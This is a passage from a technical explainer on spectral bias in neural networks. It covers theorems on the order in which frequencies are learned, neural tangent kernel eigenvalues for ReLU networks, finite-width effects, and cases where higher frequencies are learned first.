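| 5 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 3.1 | 1.03 |

With small weights, the low frequency dominates completely. With large weights, each unit is close to a sudden step, whose Fourier transform falls only as $1/k$, so the ratio for the height tends to 3. Shifting a unit introduces an extra factor of $k$, which cancels the remaining preference for the low frequency.

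This fits an experiment in which Xu and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a photograph from half of its pixels. They measured the five lowest-frequency peaks in the spectrum along one row. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.08, the peaks converged in order from low to high frequency. With a standard deviation of 1, they converged in no clear order, and the output at the unused pixels was very noisy.

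The network eventually learns the higher frequencies because of the factor $A(k)$. At $w = 1$, the height gradient from frequency 3 exceeds the one from frequency 1 only once the error at frequency 1 has fallen below about 1/24 of the error at frequency 3.

### The two theorems for small weights

Collect the input weights in a list $W = (w_1,\dots,w_m)$ and let $B_\delta$ be the ball of radius $\delta$ around zero, which contains every list of length at most $\delta$. Take any two frequencies with $|k_2| > |k_1| > 0$ at which the target has nonzero coefficients, and write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of $L(k_1)$ and $L(k_2)$ with respect to one parameter. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues guarantees positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that, for small enough $\delta$,

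$$\frac{\text{volume of the part of } B_\delta \text{ where } |g_1|>|g_2| \text{ for every parameter}}{\text{volume of } B_\delta} \ge 1 - C e^{-c/\delta}.$$

The lower frequency therefore has the larger gradient for every parameter at once, except in a share of the ball that shrinks exponentially as the weights get smaller.

The proof starts from the fact that the network's coefficients vanish as $W$ goes to zero. The residual is then just the negative of the target, so $A(k)$ is close to $|\hat f(k)|$. The higher frequency can have the larger height gradient only if the sine term for the lower one happens to be almost zero:

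$$|\sin\psi_j| \le 8R\,e^{-\pi(k_2-k_1)/2|w_j|}.$$

Here $\psi_j$ is the angle $b_jk_1/w_j-\phi(k_1)$, and $R$ is the size of the target's coefficient at $k_2$ divided by its size at $k_1$. The weights that meet this condition lie in very thin slices of the ball, and the proof adds up the volumes of these slices. The exponent contains the gap $k_2-k_1$, so the guarantee is weaker for frequencies that are close together. It is also weaker when the target has more power at the higher frequency.

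Theorem 2 goes from gradients to learning speed. It assumes a target with only the two frequencies $k_1$ and $k_2$, and a loss $L(k_1)+L(k_2)$. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to $-(g_1+g_2)$, so in continuous time

$$\frac{dL(k_1)}{dt} = -\sum(g_1^2+g_1g_2), \qquad \frac{dL(k_2)}{dt} = -\sum(g_2^2+g_1g_2),$$

with the sums running over all parameters. The product $g_1g_2$ appears in both lines and cancels in the difference:

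$$\frac{dL(k_1)}{dt}-\frac{dL(k_2)}{dt} = -\sum(g_1^2-g_2^2).$$

If $|g_1| > |g_2|$ for every parameter, the right-hand side is negative and $L(k_1)$ falls faster. By Theorem 1, this condition holds in a share $1-Ce^{-c/\delta}$ of cases.

It is hard to know how small $\delta$ must be for these guarantees to be useful. If $C$ and $c$ were both 1, the share would be at least 86% for $\delta = 0.5$ and 99.995% for $\delta = 0.1$. If $C$ were 1,000 and $c$ were still 1, the share would be at least 95% for $\delta = 0.1$, but there would be no guarantee for $\delta = 0.5$. The constants depend on the two frequencies, the target's coefficients there, the largest $a_j$ and $b_j$, and the number of units. $\delta$ also limits the Euclidean length of the vector of all the weights. In the three-wave experiment, 8,000 weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a length of about 9, and nobody has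 shown that this is small enough for the guarantees to be useful.

The exponential factor also depends on letting the input range over the whole real line. On the interval from −3.14 to 3.14, where the data are, tanh(0.1x) is almost a straight ramp. The Fourier coefficients of a ramp on an interval fall only as $1/k$, so the coefficient at frequency 1 is about 3 times the coefficient at frequency 3, rather than tens of trillions of times. The preference for the low frequency remains, but the table greatly overstates it for small weights.

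### Deeper networks under squared error

*Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) drops the restrictions to one hidden layer and small weights. It also deals with the infinite line by multiplying the network and the target by a smooth bump function that is 1 where the data are and 0 further out.

Their method is to split the squared error at a cutoff frequency $K$ and bound the share of its change that comes from above the cutoff. If $L_{>K}$ is the part of the loss from frequencies above $K$, the result has the form

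$$\frac{|dL_{>K}/dt|}{|dL/dt|} \le C K^{-m}.$$

The range of $m$ depends on a smoothness number $s$, which counts how many bounded derivatives the functions in the problem have. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The activation functions, the target and the bump function all have smoothness at least $s$, with $s \ge 1$.
- The data have a bounded probability density $\rho$.
- The parameters stay within some fixed distance of zero throughout training.
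- The square root of $\rho$ also has smoothness at least $s$.

The loss weights each input by its density $\rho$, so Parseval's theorem applies to the residual multiplied by $\sqrt\rho$. The frequencies in the bound are those of this product.

In the initial stage of training, up to any fixed time $T$ at which the gradient has not vanished, the bound holds for every $m$ from 1 to $2s-1$. The number comes from counting derivatives. The gradient of the loss at one frequency is a product of the residual's coefficient, which has $s$ derivatives' worth of decay, and the derivative of the network's coefficient with respect to the parameters, which has $s-1$. As with the ReLU corners, differentiating by a parameter costs one power. (For $s=1$, the gradient must also stay above some positive level all the way to $T$.)

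For the final stage, Luo and colleagues assume that training converges to a set of parameters with zero loss, where the loss has positive curvature in every direction. The bound then holds at all times with a single constant, but only for $m$ up to $s-1$. For intermediate stretches in which the squared error at least halves, the bound again holds for $m$ up to $s-1$, and it grows with the square root of the stretch's length. This intermediate result extends to losses other than squared error.

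| Activation function | $s$ | $m$ in the initial stage | $m$ in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | none |
| squared ReLU | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| tanh or sigmoid | unlimited | any | any |

For ReLU networks, the share is therefore bounded by $C/K$ early in training, but there is no bound for the intermediate and final stages. The other rows hold only if the target and the density are as smooth as the network. A tanh network that fits a target with a corner also has $s=1$, so its guarantees are no stronger than those for a ReLU network.

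The final-stage assumption is also hard to satisfy in practice. The three-wave experiment has 201 data points and 24,000 parameters, so where the squared error is zero, moving in most directions in parameter space leaves it unchanged to second order. The loss therefore cannot curve upwards in every direction.

### A small tail does not fix the order

All these decay rates limit what happens at very high frequencies. They don't settle which of two given frequencies the network learns first. The two-parameter model with its small factor moved to the low frequency,

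$$h(x) = 0.2\,a\sin(x) + b\sin(3x),$$

makes this clear. It contains no frequency above 3, so the share of the loss change from above any cutoff $K\ge3$ is exactly zero. It satisfies a bound of the form $CK^{-m}$ for every $m$, with $C = 3^m$. Yet it learns sin(3x) first.

The constants add to the problem. In the initial-stage theorem, $C$ is the largest value, over training so far, of

$$\frac{\int(1+\xi^2)^{m/2}\,|\nabla_\theta q(\xi)|\,d\xi}{|\nabla_\theta L|},$$

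where $q(\xi)$ is the squared residual at frequency $\xi$. Nobody knows this number in advance. If it were 50 with $m=1$, the bound would allow a share of 100% for every cutoff up to 50, and would first limit the share to a tenth at a cutoff of 500. Choosing a larger $m$ makes the bound fall faster but usually also makes $C$ larger. The denominator is the gradient of the total loss, which shrinks as training converges, so $C$ can grow without limit if the stage is extended.

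Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how little the bound restricts late training. They trained a tanh network on a sum of 500 sine waves with decreasing amplitudes. Early in training, the share of the loss change that came from frequencies above the cutoff fell as the cutoff rose, and only the lowest-frequency peak in the spectrum had a small relative error. Near the end, the share fell this way only for cutoffs beyond a certain frequency, and only the high-frequency peaks had not yet converged. Both patterns are consistent with a bound on the far tail of the spectrum.

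### A proof for any differentiable model

A more general proof makes the gap between a small tail and a learning order easier to see. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* assumes only that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, that its derivatives with respect to the parameters are bounded on bounded regions, and that all the data lie in one such region. The loss can be any differentiable function $c$ of the output and the target. In continuous time, training changes the output at $x$ by

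$$\frac{dh(x)}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\nabla_\theta h(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta h(x_i)\big]\,c'(h(x_i),y_i).$$

The proof sets the model to zero outside the region that contains the data. The right-hand side is then a bounded function on a bounded region, so it has a finite integral. By the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, the Fourier transform of such a function goes to zero as the frequency goes to infinity, because the positive and negative halves of a very fast wave cancel. So the rate of change of $\hat h(\mathbf k)$ also goes to zero.

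The theorem covers every common network, whatever its width, depth or initial weights, but it gives no rate of decay. It would also hold if training increased the loss, since reversing the sign of the change doesn't affect its size. The theorem applies even to procedures that don't learn low frequencies first, so it cannot explain that order.

The paper's own experiments suggest that the missing rate matters. The paper compares two networks with Gaussian activation functions, which are bell-shaped bumps, trained on a few samples of a smooth curve. Both networks started with little high-frequency content. The one that started with small random weights converged to a smooth curve, while the one that had first been trained to output a constant converged to a jagged curve. The theorem applies to both, but learning speed fell off more gently with frequency in the second network, so high frequencies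 began to change before the low ones had converged.

What a network learns also depends on its output at the start of training. A ReLU network was trained first on a fast sine wave and then on sparse samples of a slow one. It added the slow wave but kept the fast one, because the training error was already zero. The researchers looked for the same effect in image classifiers by training them on shuffled labels before the correct ones. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, classified 87.2% of new images correctly when it started from random weights and 62.7% when it was first trained on shuffled labels. Training accuracy was perfect in both cases. Training on shuffled labels made the classifiers' outputs more sensitive to small changes in the pixels, but it probably changed other things too, so this is weaker evidence about frequency than the experiments with curves.

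### Conditions for a strict order

In October 2026, Wang and Gu proved conditions under which one frequency must be learned before another. They did so for a simpler kind of model,

$$h(x) = \sum_{s=1}^n c_s\,\phi_s(x),$$

where the functions $\phi_s$ are fixed and gradient descent trains only the coefficients $c_s$, starting from zero.

A high frequency can be missing from such a model for two reasons. The model may be unable to represent it, or may learn it slowly. Wang and Gu measure the first with a capacity $\ell_k$, the share of the wave's squared size that the model can represent, which lies between 0 and 1. They measure the second with a speed $\bar\lambda_k$, the average rate at which training removes the error in the part that the model can represent. If $(\phi_s)_k$ is the Fourier coefficient of $\phi_s$ at $k$, the two are related by

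$$\ell_k\,\bar\lambda_k = \sum_{s=1}^n |(\phi_s)_k|^2.$$

The right-hand side measures how strongly the output at frequency $k$ responds to the parameters. Rahaman and colleagues showed that this kind of quantity is small at high frequencies. It can be small either because the speed is low or because the capacity is low. If the capacity is low, the network may quickly learn the little it can represent and then stop. The founding arguments do not distinguish between these two cases.

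For a fixed set of smooth functions $\phi_s$, limited capacity alone can explain why high frequencies are poorly fitted. Suppose the Fourier coefficients of the $\phi_s$ fall at least as fast as $k^{-p}$, while the target's coefficients fall more slowly, as $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<p$. Wang and Gu prove that the fraction $|\hat h_k|/|\hat f_k|$ is then at most a constant times $k^{\alpha-p}$ at every training step, including after convergence, so more training would not fit the high frequencies.

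Smoothness does not guarantee an order either. For the functions $\phi_s$, Wang and Gu used the waves with frequencies from −20 to 20, which are infinitely smooth, and scaled them all to the same size. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step removed 1% of the remaining error at every frequency, so after 100 steps the model had learned 63.4% of each wave.

To get a strict order, they define the learning time $T_\varepsilon(k)$ as the number of steps until the error at $k$, measured from the best value the model can reach, has fallen to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value. They derive a lower bound $L_\varepsilon(k)$ and an upper bound $U_\varepsilon(k)$ for it. If

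$$U_\varepsilon(k) < L_\varepsilon(k'),$$

then a model trained on the wave $k$ alone finishes before the same model trained on $k'$ alone. A simpler condition that implies this one is

$$\bar\lambda_{k'} < \kappa(\varepsilon)\,\lambda^H_k, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = \frac{e\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}{1+e\varepsilon(1+\log(1/\varepsilon))}.$$

Here $\lambda^H_k$ is the harmonic mean of the speeds at which the model learns the different parts of wave $k$. It gives great weight to the slowest parts, which could delay learning the whole wave. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\kappa$ is about 0.33, so the average speed for $k'$ must be less than about a third of the harmonic mean for $k$.

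These conditions compare speeds, and the faster wave need not have the lower frequency. The lower-frequency wave is faster if the functions are waves scaled down by $1/(1+|k|)$, because each step then multiplies the error at $k$ by $1-\eta/(1+|k|)^2$. With $\eta=1$, the error at frequency 1 falls below a tenth of its initial value after 9 steps, and the error at frequency 3 does so after 36. Scaling the waves up by $1+|k|$ would reverse the order. For other sets of functions, making $k'$ larger helps only if the capacity at $k'$ doesn't fall too fast, and it often falls too fast.

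The numerical tests used 32 frequencies, which form 496 pairs. The condition $U_\varepsilon(k)<L_\varepsilon(k')$ determined the order within 206 pairs for a model made of 64 Legendre polynomials, and within 317 pairs for one made of 65 scaled waves. The lower frequency came first in all of these pairs. The remaining pairs may have the same order, but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

A separate theorem covers two waves in the same target, where learning one disturbs the error in the other. It requires the model to represent both waves reasonably well, and it accounts for their heights because a large difference in height can change the order in which they are learned. With equal heights and frequencies of $0.5\pi$ and $9.5\pi$, the errors fell below a tenth and stayed there after 6 and 111 steps, respectively, for the Legendre polynomials, and after 8 and 47 steps for the scaled waves.

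Unlike the founding papers, these results bound learning times, but they depend on the functions $\phi_s$ staying fixed. In a neural network with one hidden layer, the corresponding functions are $\sigma(w_jx+b_j)$, and training changes $w_j$ and $b_j$ as well as the heights. The conditions could therefore apply to a network only while its response to each parameter stays nearly constant, which is a reasonable approximation mainly for very wide networks.

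## Calculating how fast each frequency is learned

When a very wide network trains on squared error, the residual obeys a linear equation, and solving it gives a decay rate for the error at each frequency.

### The residual equation

In continuous time, gradient descent moves the parameters at the speed

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac12\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = -\frac1n\sum_j r(x_j)\,\nabla_\theta h(x_j).$$

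The factor ½ only sets the unit of time, and it cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square. Since the residual changes exactly as fast as the output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dr(x_i)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta h(x_i)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,r(x_j), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta h(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta h(x').$$

With $r$ for the list of residuals and $K$ for the matrix with entries $K(x_i,x_j)/n$, this is

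$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -Kr.$$

The function $K(x,x')$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a step that corrects the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. The equation holds for any differentiable network at every moment of training, but $K$ depends on the current parameters. If $K$ changes during training, the equation usually has no simple solution. (With cross-entropy the equation is not linear in the logits, even when $K$ is fixed.)

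Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, explains why width keeps $K$ nearly fixed. Take one hidden layer with $m$ units and a factor of $1/\sqrt m$ in front:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The kernel is then an average over the $m$ units, and with random initial weights it converges to a fixed function as $m$ grows. Each parameter affects the output by only about $1/\sqrt m$, and training moves it by a similarly small amount. Together these movements fit the target but barely change the kernel. Researchers call this lazy training. With a factor of $1/m$ in front instead, the units have to move much further, so the kernel can change during training however wide the network is.

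### Why waves decay independently on a circle

Suppose the inputs lie on a circle, $x = (\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$, and the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction. The wide-network kernel then stays the same when both inputs rotate by the same angle, so it depends only on the angle between them: $K(\varphi,\varphi') = \kappa(\varphi-\varphi')$.

For data spread evenly around the circle, applying this kernel to a wave with $k$ cycles gives

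$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\kappa(\varphi-\varphi')\,e^{ik\varphi'}\,d\varphi' = \lambda_k\,e^{ik\varphi}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\kappa(u)\,e^{-iku}\,du.$$

The derivation uses only the substitution $u = \varphi-\varphi'$. Applying the kernel to the wave multiplies it by $\lambda_k$, so the wave is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The same argument works for $n$ evenly spaced points, but unevenly spaced points would mix the waves.

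Each Fourier coefficient of the residual now has its own equation, $d\hat r_k/dt = -\lambda_k\hat r_k$, with the solution

$$\hat r_k(t) = e^{-\lambda_k t}\,\hat r_k(0).$$

By Parseval's theorem, the loss at any time is the sum of the squares:

$$L(t) = \sum_k |\hat r_k(0)|^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}.$$

If the output starts at zero, the relative error at frequency $k$ is $e^{-\lambda_k t}$. The wave's height in the target cancels out, so tall and short waves of the same frequency take equally long to learn. The relative error falls to a fraction $\varepsilon$ after time $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda_k$.

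The eigenvalue also has a direct meaning in terms of the parameters $\theta_p$:

$$\lambda_k = \sum_p\left|\frac{\partial\hat h_k}{\partial\theta_p}\right|^2.$$

These are the derivatives that Rahaman and colleagues bounded, and the eigenvalue turns them into a learning time.

### An example with three frequencies

Take a residual with equal amounts of frequencies 1, 3 and 5, and let their rates be 1, 1/9 and 1/25. Frequency 1 falls to 1% of its starting size at $t = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$. By then frequency 3 has only fallen to $e^{-4.6/9}$, or 60%, and frequency 5 to $e^{-4.6/25}$, or 83%. The remaining share of the loss is the average of the three squares:

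$$\frac{0.01^2+0.60^2+0.83^2}{3} \approx 0.35.$$

| time | frequency 1 | frequency 3 | frequency 5 | loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 89% | 96% | 62% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 60% | 83% | 35% |
| 20 | 0% | 11% | 45% | 7% |
| 41.4 | 0% | 1% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 115 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.003% |

On a logarithmic plot, a single exponential is a straight line. This loss curve instead flattens from a slope of −0.77 to −0.08, so the loss may still fall much further after the curve seems to have levelled off.

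The loss alone does not show how much of the target the network has learned. If the waves had heights 1, 1/3 and 1/5 instead, the relative errors at $t = 4.6$ would still be 1%, 60% and 83%, but only 6% of the initial loss would remain.

A larger learning rate does not eliminate the difference in learning speed between frequencies. With a step size of $\eta$, each step multiplies the error at frequency $k$ by $1-\eta\lambda_k$, so the error at the fastest-learned frequency diverges once $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$. At $\eta = 1$, the error at frequency 1 disappears in a single step, while the error at frequency 5 takes 113 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value.

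When a target has infinitely many frequencies, the total loss can fall more slowly than exponentially, even though the error at each frequency decays exponentially. A square wave, for example, contains every odd frequency $k$ with a height proportional to $1/k$. If the rates are $1/k^2$, the error at frequencies below about $\sqrt t$ has mostly gone by time $t$, and the higher frequencies contribute a loss of about $1/\sqrt t$. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as long.

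### The rates for a ReLU network

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the rates for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, on evenly spread data. They trained only the hidden layer and held the output weights at 1 or −1. For frequencies from 1 upwards, and up to a common factor, the eigenvalues are as follows:

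| frequency $k$ | no bias terms | with bias terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/4$ | $1/8+1/\pi^2$ |
| even | $\dfrac{2(k^2+1)}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}$ | $\dfrac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}$ |
| odd, from 3 | 0 | $\dfrac{1}{\pi^2k^2}$ |

The bias terms are the shifts $b_j$ inside the activation function. Earlier theory left them out because they made no difference to its results. They matter here because the network cannot learn odd frequencies of 3 or higher without them.

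The reason is a symmetry in the ReLU, $\sigma(z) = z/2+|z|/2$. On the circle, a unit without a bias has $z = \|w\|\cos(\varphi-\psi)$ for some angle $\psi$. The $z/2$ term is a pure wave of frequency 1, and the $|z|/2$ term repeats every half turn, so it contains only even frequencies. This is true for any weights, so adding units or training longer can't help. A bias shifts the cosine up or down before the ReLU is applied, which breaks the half-turn symmetry.

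A bias-free network can still match an odd frequency at a finite set of points. Basri and colleagues took 51 samples of cos(3θ) and fitted the output weights of such a network with 2,000 hidden units. It passed through every sample but fluctuated widely between them. This is possible because of aliasing. On 51 evenly spaced points, cos(48θ) has the same values as cos(3θ), and 48 is even. When they instead trained the hidden layer by gradient descent on 1,001 points, 1,800 iterations had no significant effect on the error at odd frequencies. With that many points, the lowest even frequency that matches frequency 3 at every sample is 998, which has a tiny eigenvalue.

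For the frequencies that a network can learn, the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$ when $k$ is large, so the learning time should grow as $k^2$. Basri and colleagues tested this by training networks on one wave at a time and counting the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The measured time grew as $k^{1.94}$ for the two-layer network with biases and $k^{2.15}$ for the one without. Deeper networks, which the theory does not cover, gave exponents of 1.94 with five hidden layers and 2.11 with ten hidden layers and skip connections. With cross-entropy, the exponent was 2.34. Basri and colleagues fitted one constant in the predicted curves to the data, so the experiments test how learning time grows with frequency, not the absolute times. At very low frequencies, learning was slightly slower than the theory predicts.

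Another of their examples fits the $k^2$ rule less well. A network learning the sum of two waves fitted frequency 4 after 50 epochs but needed about 22,000 to fit frequency 14. The rule predicts a ratio of about 12, but the observed ratio is about 440. The two times probably refer to different levels of accuracy, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Kalvankar trains both layers, which changes the eigenvalues slightly, to about 0.55 for the constant, 0.35 for frequency 1, 0.079 for frequency 2, 0.011 for frequency 3 and 0.0041 for frequency 5. Frequencies 3 and 5 follow the $1/k^2$ rule exactly, but the error at frequency 1 decays 31 times as fast as at frequency 3 and 87 times as fast as at frequency 5, instead of the 9 and 25 times the rule predicts. When the error at frequency 1 has fallen to 1% of its initial value, 86% of the error remains at frequency 3 and 95% at frequency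 5, and the loss is still at 55%. The simple rule therefore understates how strongly this network favours the lowest frequencies.

### More than two inputs

With more input coordinates, the circle becomes a sphere, and spherical harmonics replace the waves. These are polynomials restricted to the sphere, and their degree $k$ plays the role of frequency. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies a two-layer ReLU network without biases on this sphere. It shows that with $d$ input coordinates, the eigenvalues for even degrees much larger than $d$ are at least of order $k^{-d}$. This agrees with the result for the circle, where $d = 2$. It also agrees with measurements by Basri and colleagues on an ordinary sphere, where $d = 3$ and the learning time grew as $k$ to a power between 2.74 and 3.13.

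The number of coordinates $d$ in an image is much larger than any degree $k$ that a network is likely to learn, so the bound for even degrees is of order $d^{\,1-k}$, which is much larger than $k^{-d}$. The number of harmonics is also an obstacle, because a network cannot determine more independent components than it has training examples. With 784 pixels, there are 307,719 independent harmonics of degree 2 alone.

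Cao and colleagues also proved a result for networks of finite width and for any distribution of inputs on the sphere. Take the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue in that group. After $T$ steps, the part of the residual in this group is at most

$$2(1-\lambda)^T \times \text{(the target's part in the group)} + \epsilon.$$

The width must be at least a polynomial in $T$, $1/\lambda$ and $1/\epsilon$. Components with large eigenvalues therefore need less width, and a network too narrow to fit the whole target can still learn its low-degree part. The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, and the eigenvalue formulas give lower bounds on the eigenvalues. Together they guarantee that low degrees are learned quickly, but they do not prove that high degrees are learned slowly.

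Cao and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 points in ten dimensions. The target had components of degrees 1, 2 and 4. They left out degree 3 because its eigenvalue is zero in a network without biases. The network learned the components in order of increasing degree, even when the higher degrees had larger coefficients, and the error curves were close to straight lines on a logarithmic plot. The order was the same on three moderately uneven data distributions. When the target contained all degrees, some errors did not fall steadily at first, which the researchers attribute to components they were not tracking.

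### A model with an exactly fixed kernel

Infinite width is not the only way to get a fixed kernel. Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, fix the corners of the ReLU units in advance and train only their heights. On the interval from 0 to 1, their model is

$$h(x) = \int_0^1\psi(z)\,\sigma(x-z)\,dz + b + cx,$$

where gradient descent adjusts the function $\psi$ and the numbers $b$ and $c$. The output is linear in all of these, so the kernel never changes. The second derivative of a ReLU is a spike at its corner, so differentiating the model twice gives $h'' = \psi$. Exactly one $\psi$ therefore represents each smooth function.

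The kernel undoes four derivatives: applying it to a function $f$ gives the solution of $w'''' = f$ with certain conditions at the two ends. Four derivatives multiply a wave of frequency $j$ by $j^4$, so the eigenvalues fall as $j^{-4}$. The eigenfunctions are not exact sinusoids because of the ends, and $j$ is strictly the index of an eigenfunction. After $n$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the model has learned the components up to about

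$$j \approx (\eta n)^{1/4}.$$

Doubling the range of frequencies takes 16 times as many steps.

Basri and colleagues found a decay of only $k^{-2}$ because they trained the hidden layer. The eigenvalue sums the squares of the parameters' effects, so the $1/k^2$ effect of changing a corner's height becomes $k^{-4}$, and the $1/k$ effect of moving the corner becomes $k^{-2}$. Training different parameters can therefore greatly change the strength of spectral bias, even with the same activation function.

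Macià and Nakamura also replace the ReLU with $e^{-|x|}$ and let the input range over the whole real line. Sinusoids are then exact eigenfunctions, and each step multiplies the error at $\xi$ cycles per unit length by

$$1-\frac{8\eta}{(1+(2\pi\xi)^2)^2}.$$

This factor grows with $\xi$, so the error at the lower of any two frequencies decays faster. With $\eta = 0.1$, the model learns frequencies up to about 1.5 cycles per unit after 10,000 steps and 3 after 160,000.

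### When the width is finite

Kalvankar tested how well the fixed rates describe narrower networks on the circle. If the kernel does not change during training, its entries for any fixed set of low frequencies differ from the infinite-width values by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$. An error of a given size matters much more for a small eigenvalue than for a large one. For example, an error of 0.005 would change the rate of frequency 1 by about 1%, but it is larger than the rate of frequency 5.

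A finite sample has a similar effect. If $n$ points fall at random on the circle, the average rate at frequency $k$ becomes

$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)\lambda_k+\frac{1.5}{n}.$$

With 100 points, the added term is 0.015, more than the original rate at frequency 3. With 4,096 points, it raises the rate at frequency 5 by about 9%. In Kalvankar's experiments with 4,096 points, the errors followed the corrected rates early in training but later drifted from them. Rescaling each frequency by its predicted rate removed most of the differences in learning speed, which is good evidence that the eigenvalues cause the order in which frequencies are learned.

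Letting the kernel change causes the larger departure. Kalvankar trained networks with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units on a target with frequencies 0 to 6, and compared each with a version whose kernel stayed fixed. At widths 128 and 256, the networks with changing kernels reached a lower loss. At 512 the difference was smaller, and at 1,024 the fixed-kernel version did better.

At width 128, the changing kernel's strength at frequencies 0 and 1, meaning the average rate at which it removes error there, rose by a large factor. Frequency 2 gained less, and the higher frequencies stayed weak, so training a narrow network strengthened its existing preference for low frequencies. The changing kernel's advantage did not come from better alignment with the Fourier waves, and for several higher frequencies the alignment got worse.

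The amplitudes of the waves in the target do not seem to explain this, because the strength at low frequencies also rose when all the waves had equal amplitudes and when the higher frequencies had larger ones. Kalvankar suggests that the form of the input is the cause. Each hidden unit receives $\|w\|\cos(\varphi-\psi)+b$, which already contains frequencies 0 and 1, and only the ReLU introduces the others. Training on a target without those two frequencies would test this idea, but the thesis does not do so. The link between the stronger kernel and the lower loss is also only a correlation, observed in a single architecture.

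### When higher frequencies come first

Nothing in the residual equation requires $\lambda_k$ to fall with $k$. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint I*, give a simple model in which it rises over part of the spectrum. The output is an average of identical bell-shaped bumps on a circle, and training moves the bumps without changing their height or their width $h$. If they start out evenly spread, the initial rates are proportional to

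$$k^2e^{-h^2k^2/2}.$$

The exponential comes from the smoothness of the bumps, and the factor $k^2$ comes from moving them. The rate therefore rises until $k = \sqrt2/h$ and then falls. It is zero at $k = 0$ because moving the bumps cannot change the average output.

With wide bumps ($h = 1$), the rate at frequency 1 is about six times the rate at frequency 3, and the model learned frequency 1 first even though frequency 3 had four times the weight in the target distribution of bumps. With narrow bumps ($h = 0.2$), the rate peaks at about $k = 7$ and is about 15 times as high at frequency 5 as at frequency 1. E and colleagues found that the model learned frequency 5 first in this case. The loss was squared error in both cases, so the reversal comes from the kernel.

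The starting residual can also make high frequencies appear to come first. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, argues that the initial error can reverse the usual order in ReLU networks on a sphere. Zhai counts the principle as violated when the error coefficient at the higher frequency changes at least as fast as the coefficient at the lower frequency. With a fixed kernel, this absolute speed is $\lambda_k|\hat r_k|$, so it depends on the remaining error. Suppose the rates at frequencies 1 and 3 are 1 and 1/9, but the residual starts ten times as large at frequency 3. The error at frequency 3 then initially changes 1.11 times as fast as the error at frequency 1, which counts as a violation. Yet when the error at frequency 1 has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error at frequency 3 is still at 60% of its initial value.

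By this criterion, even the example with equal starting sizes violates the principle after $t \approx 2.5$. By then the error at frequency 1 has fallen to about 8% of its starting size, so the error at frequency 3 shrinks faster in absolute terms. The low frequency is still learned first, so absolute speed is a poor test of the order of learning.

A different starting residual can change which frequency first reaches a given accuracy, even though the rates stay the same. If the untrained output matches frequency 3 to within 5%, the relative error there is below 10% from the beginning, while the error at frequency 1 doesn't fall to 10% until $t = 2.3$.

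Zhai also reports that training the directions of the hidden units can either preserve the advantage of low frequencies or let high frequencies emerge sooner. Changing these directions changes the kernel, so its eigenvalues at the start of training no longer determine the order in which the network learns frequencies.

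## Correcting for unevenly spread data

The decay rates for the circle apply to evenly spread data. When data cluster, the sampled waves overlap and cross terms remain in the squared error, so an error at one frequency affects how the network learns another.

### Cross terms from one missing point

Take the eight evenly spaced points $x_j = j\pi/4$ and remove point $m$. For two different frequencies $k$ and $l$, the average product over the seven remaining points is

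$$\frac17\sum_{j\neq m} e^{2\pi i j(k-l)/8} = -\frac17\,e^{2\pi i m(k-l)/8},$$

because the sum over all eight points is zero. Every pair of different frequencies now overlaps with size 1/7 instead of 0.

Suppose the missing point is $x_1$ and the residual is again $\sin(x)+0.5\sin(3x)$. The remaining squared residuals add to 3.875, so the loss is 0.554. The two waves on their own still contribute 0.5 and 0.125, and the cross term is −0.071. If the second wave changes sign, the cross term becomes +0.071 and the loss rises to 0.696, so the heights of the waves alone no longer determine the loss.

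The same mixing appears in the residual equation for a wide network. Let $\rho$ be the density of the data around the circle, scaled so that its average is 1. Each data point pulls on the output, so the residual enters the equation multiplied by $\rho$. Xu and colleagues write a finite dataset this way, with a density made of one spike per data point. In terms of Fourier coefficients,

$$\frac{d\hat r_k}{dt} = -\lambda_k\sum_l \hat\rho_{k-l}\,\hat r_l.$$

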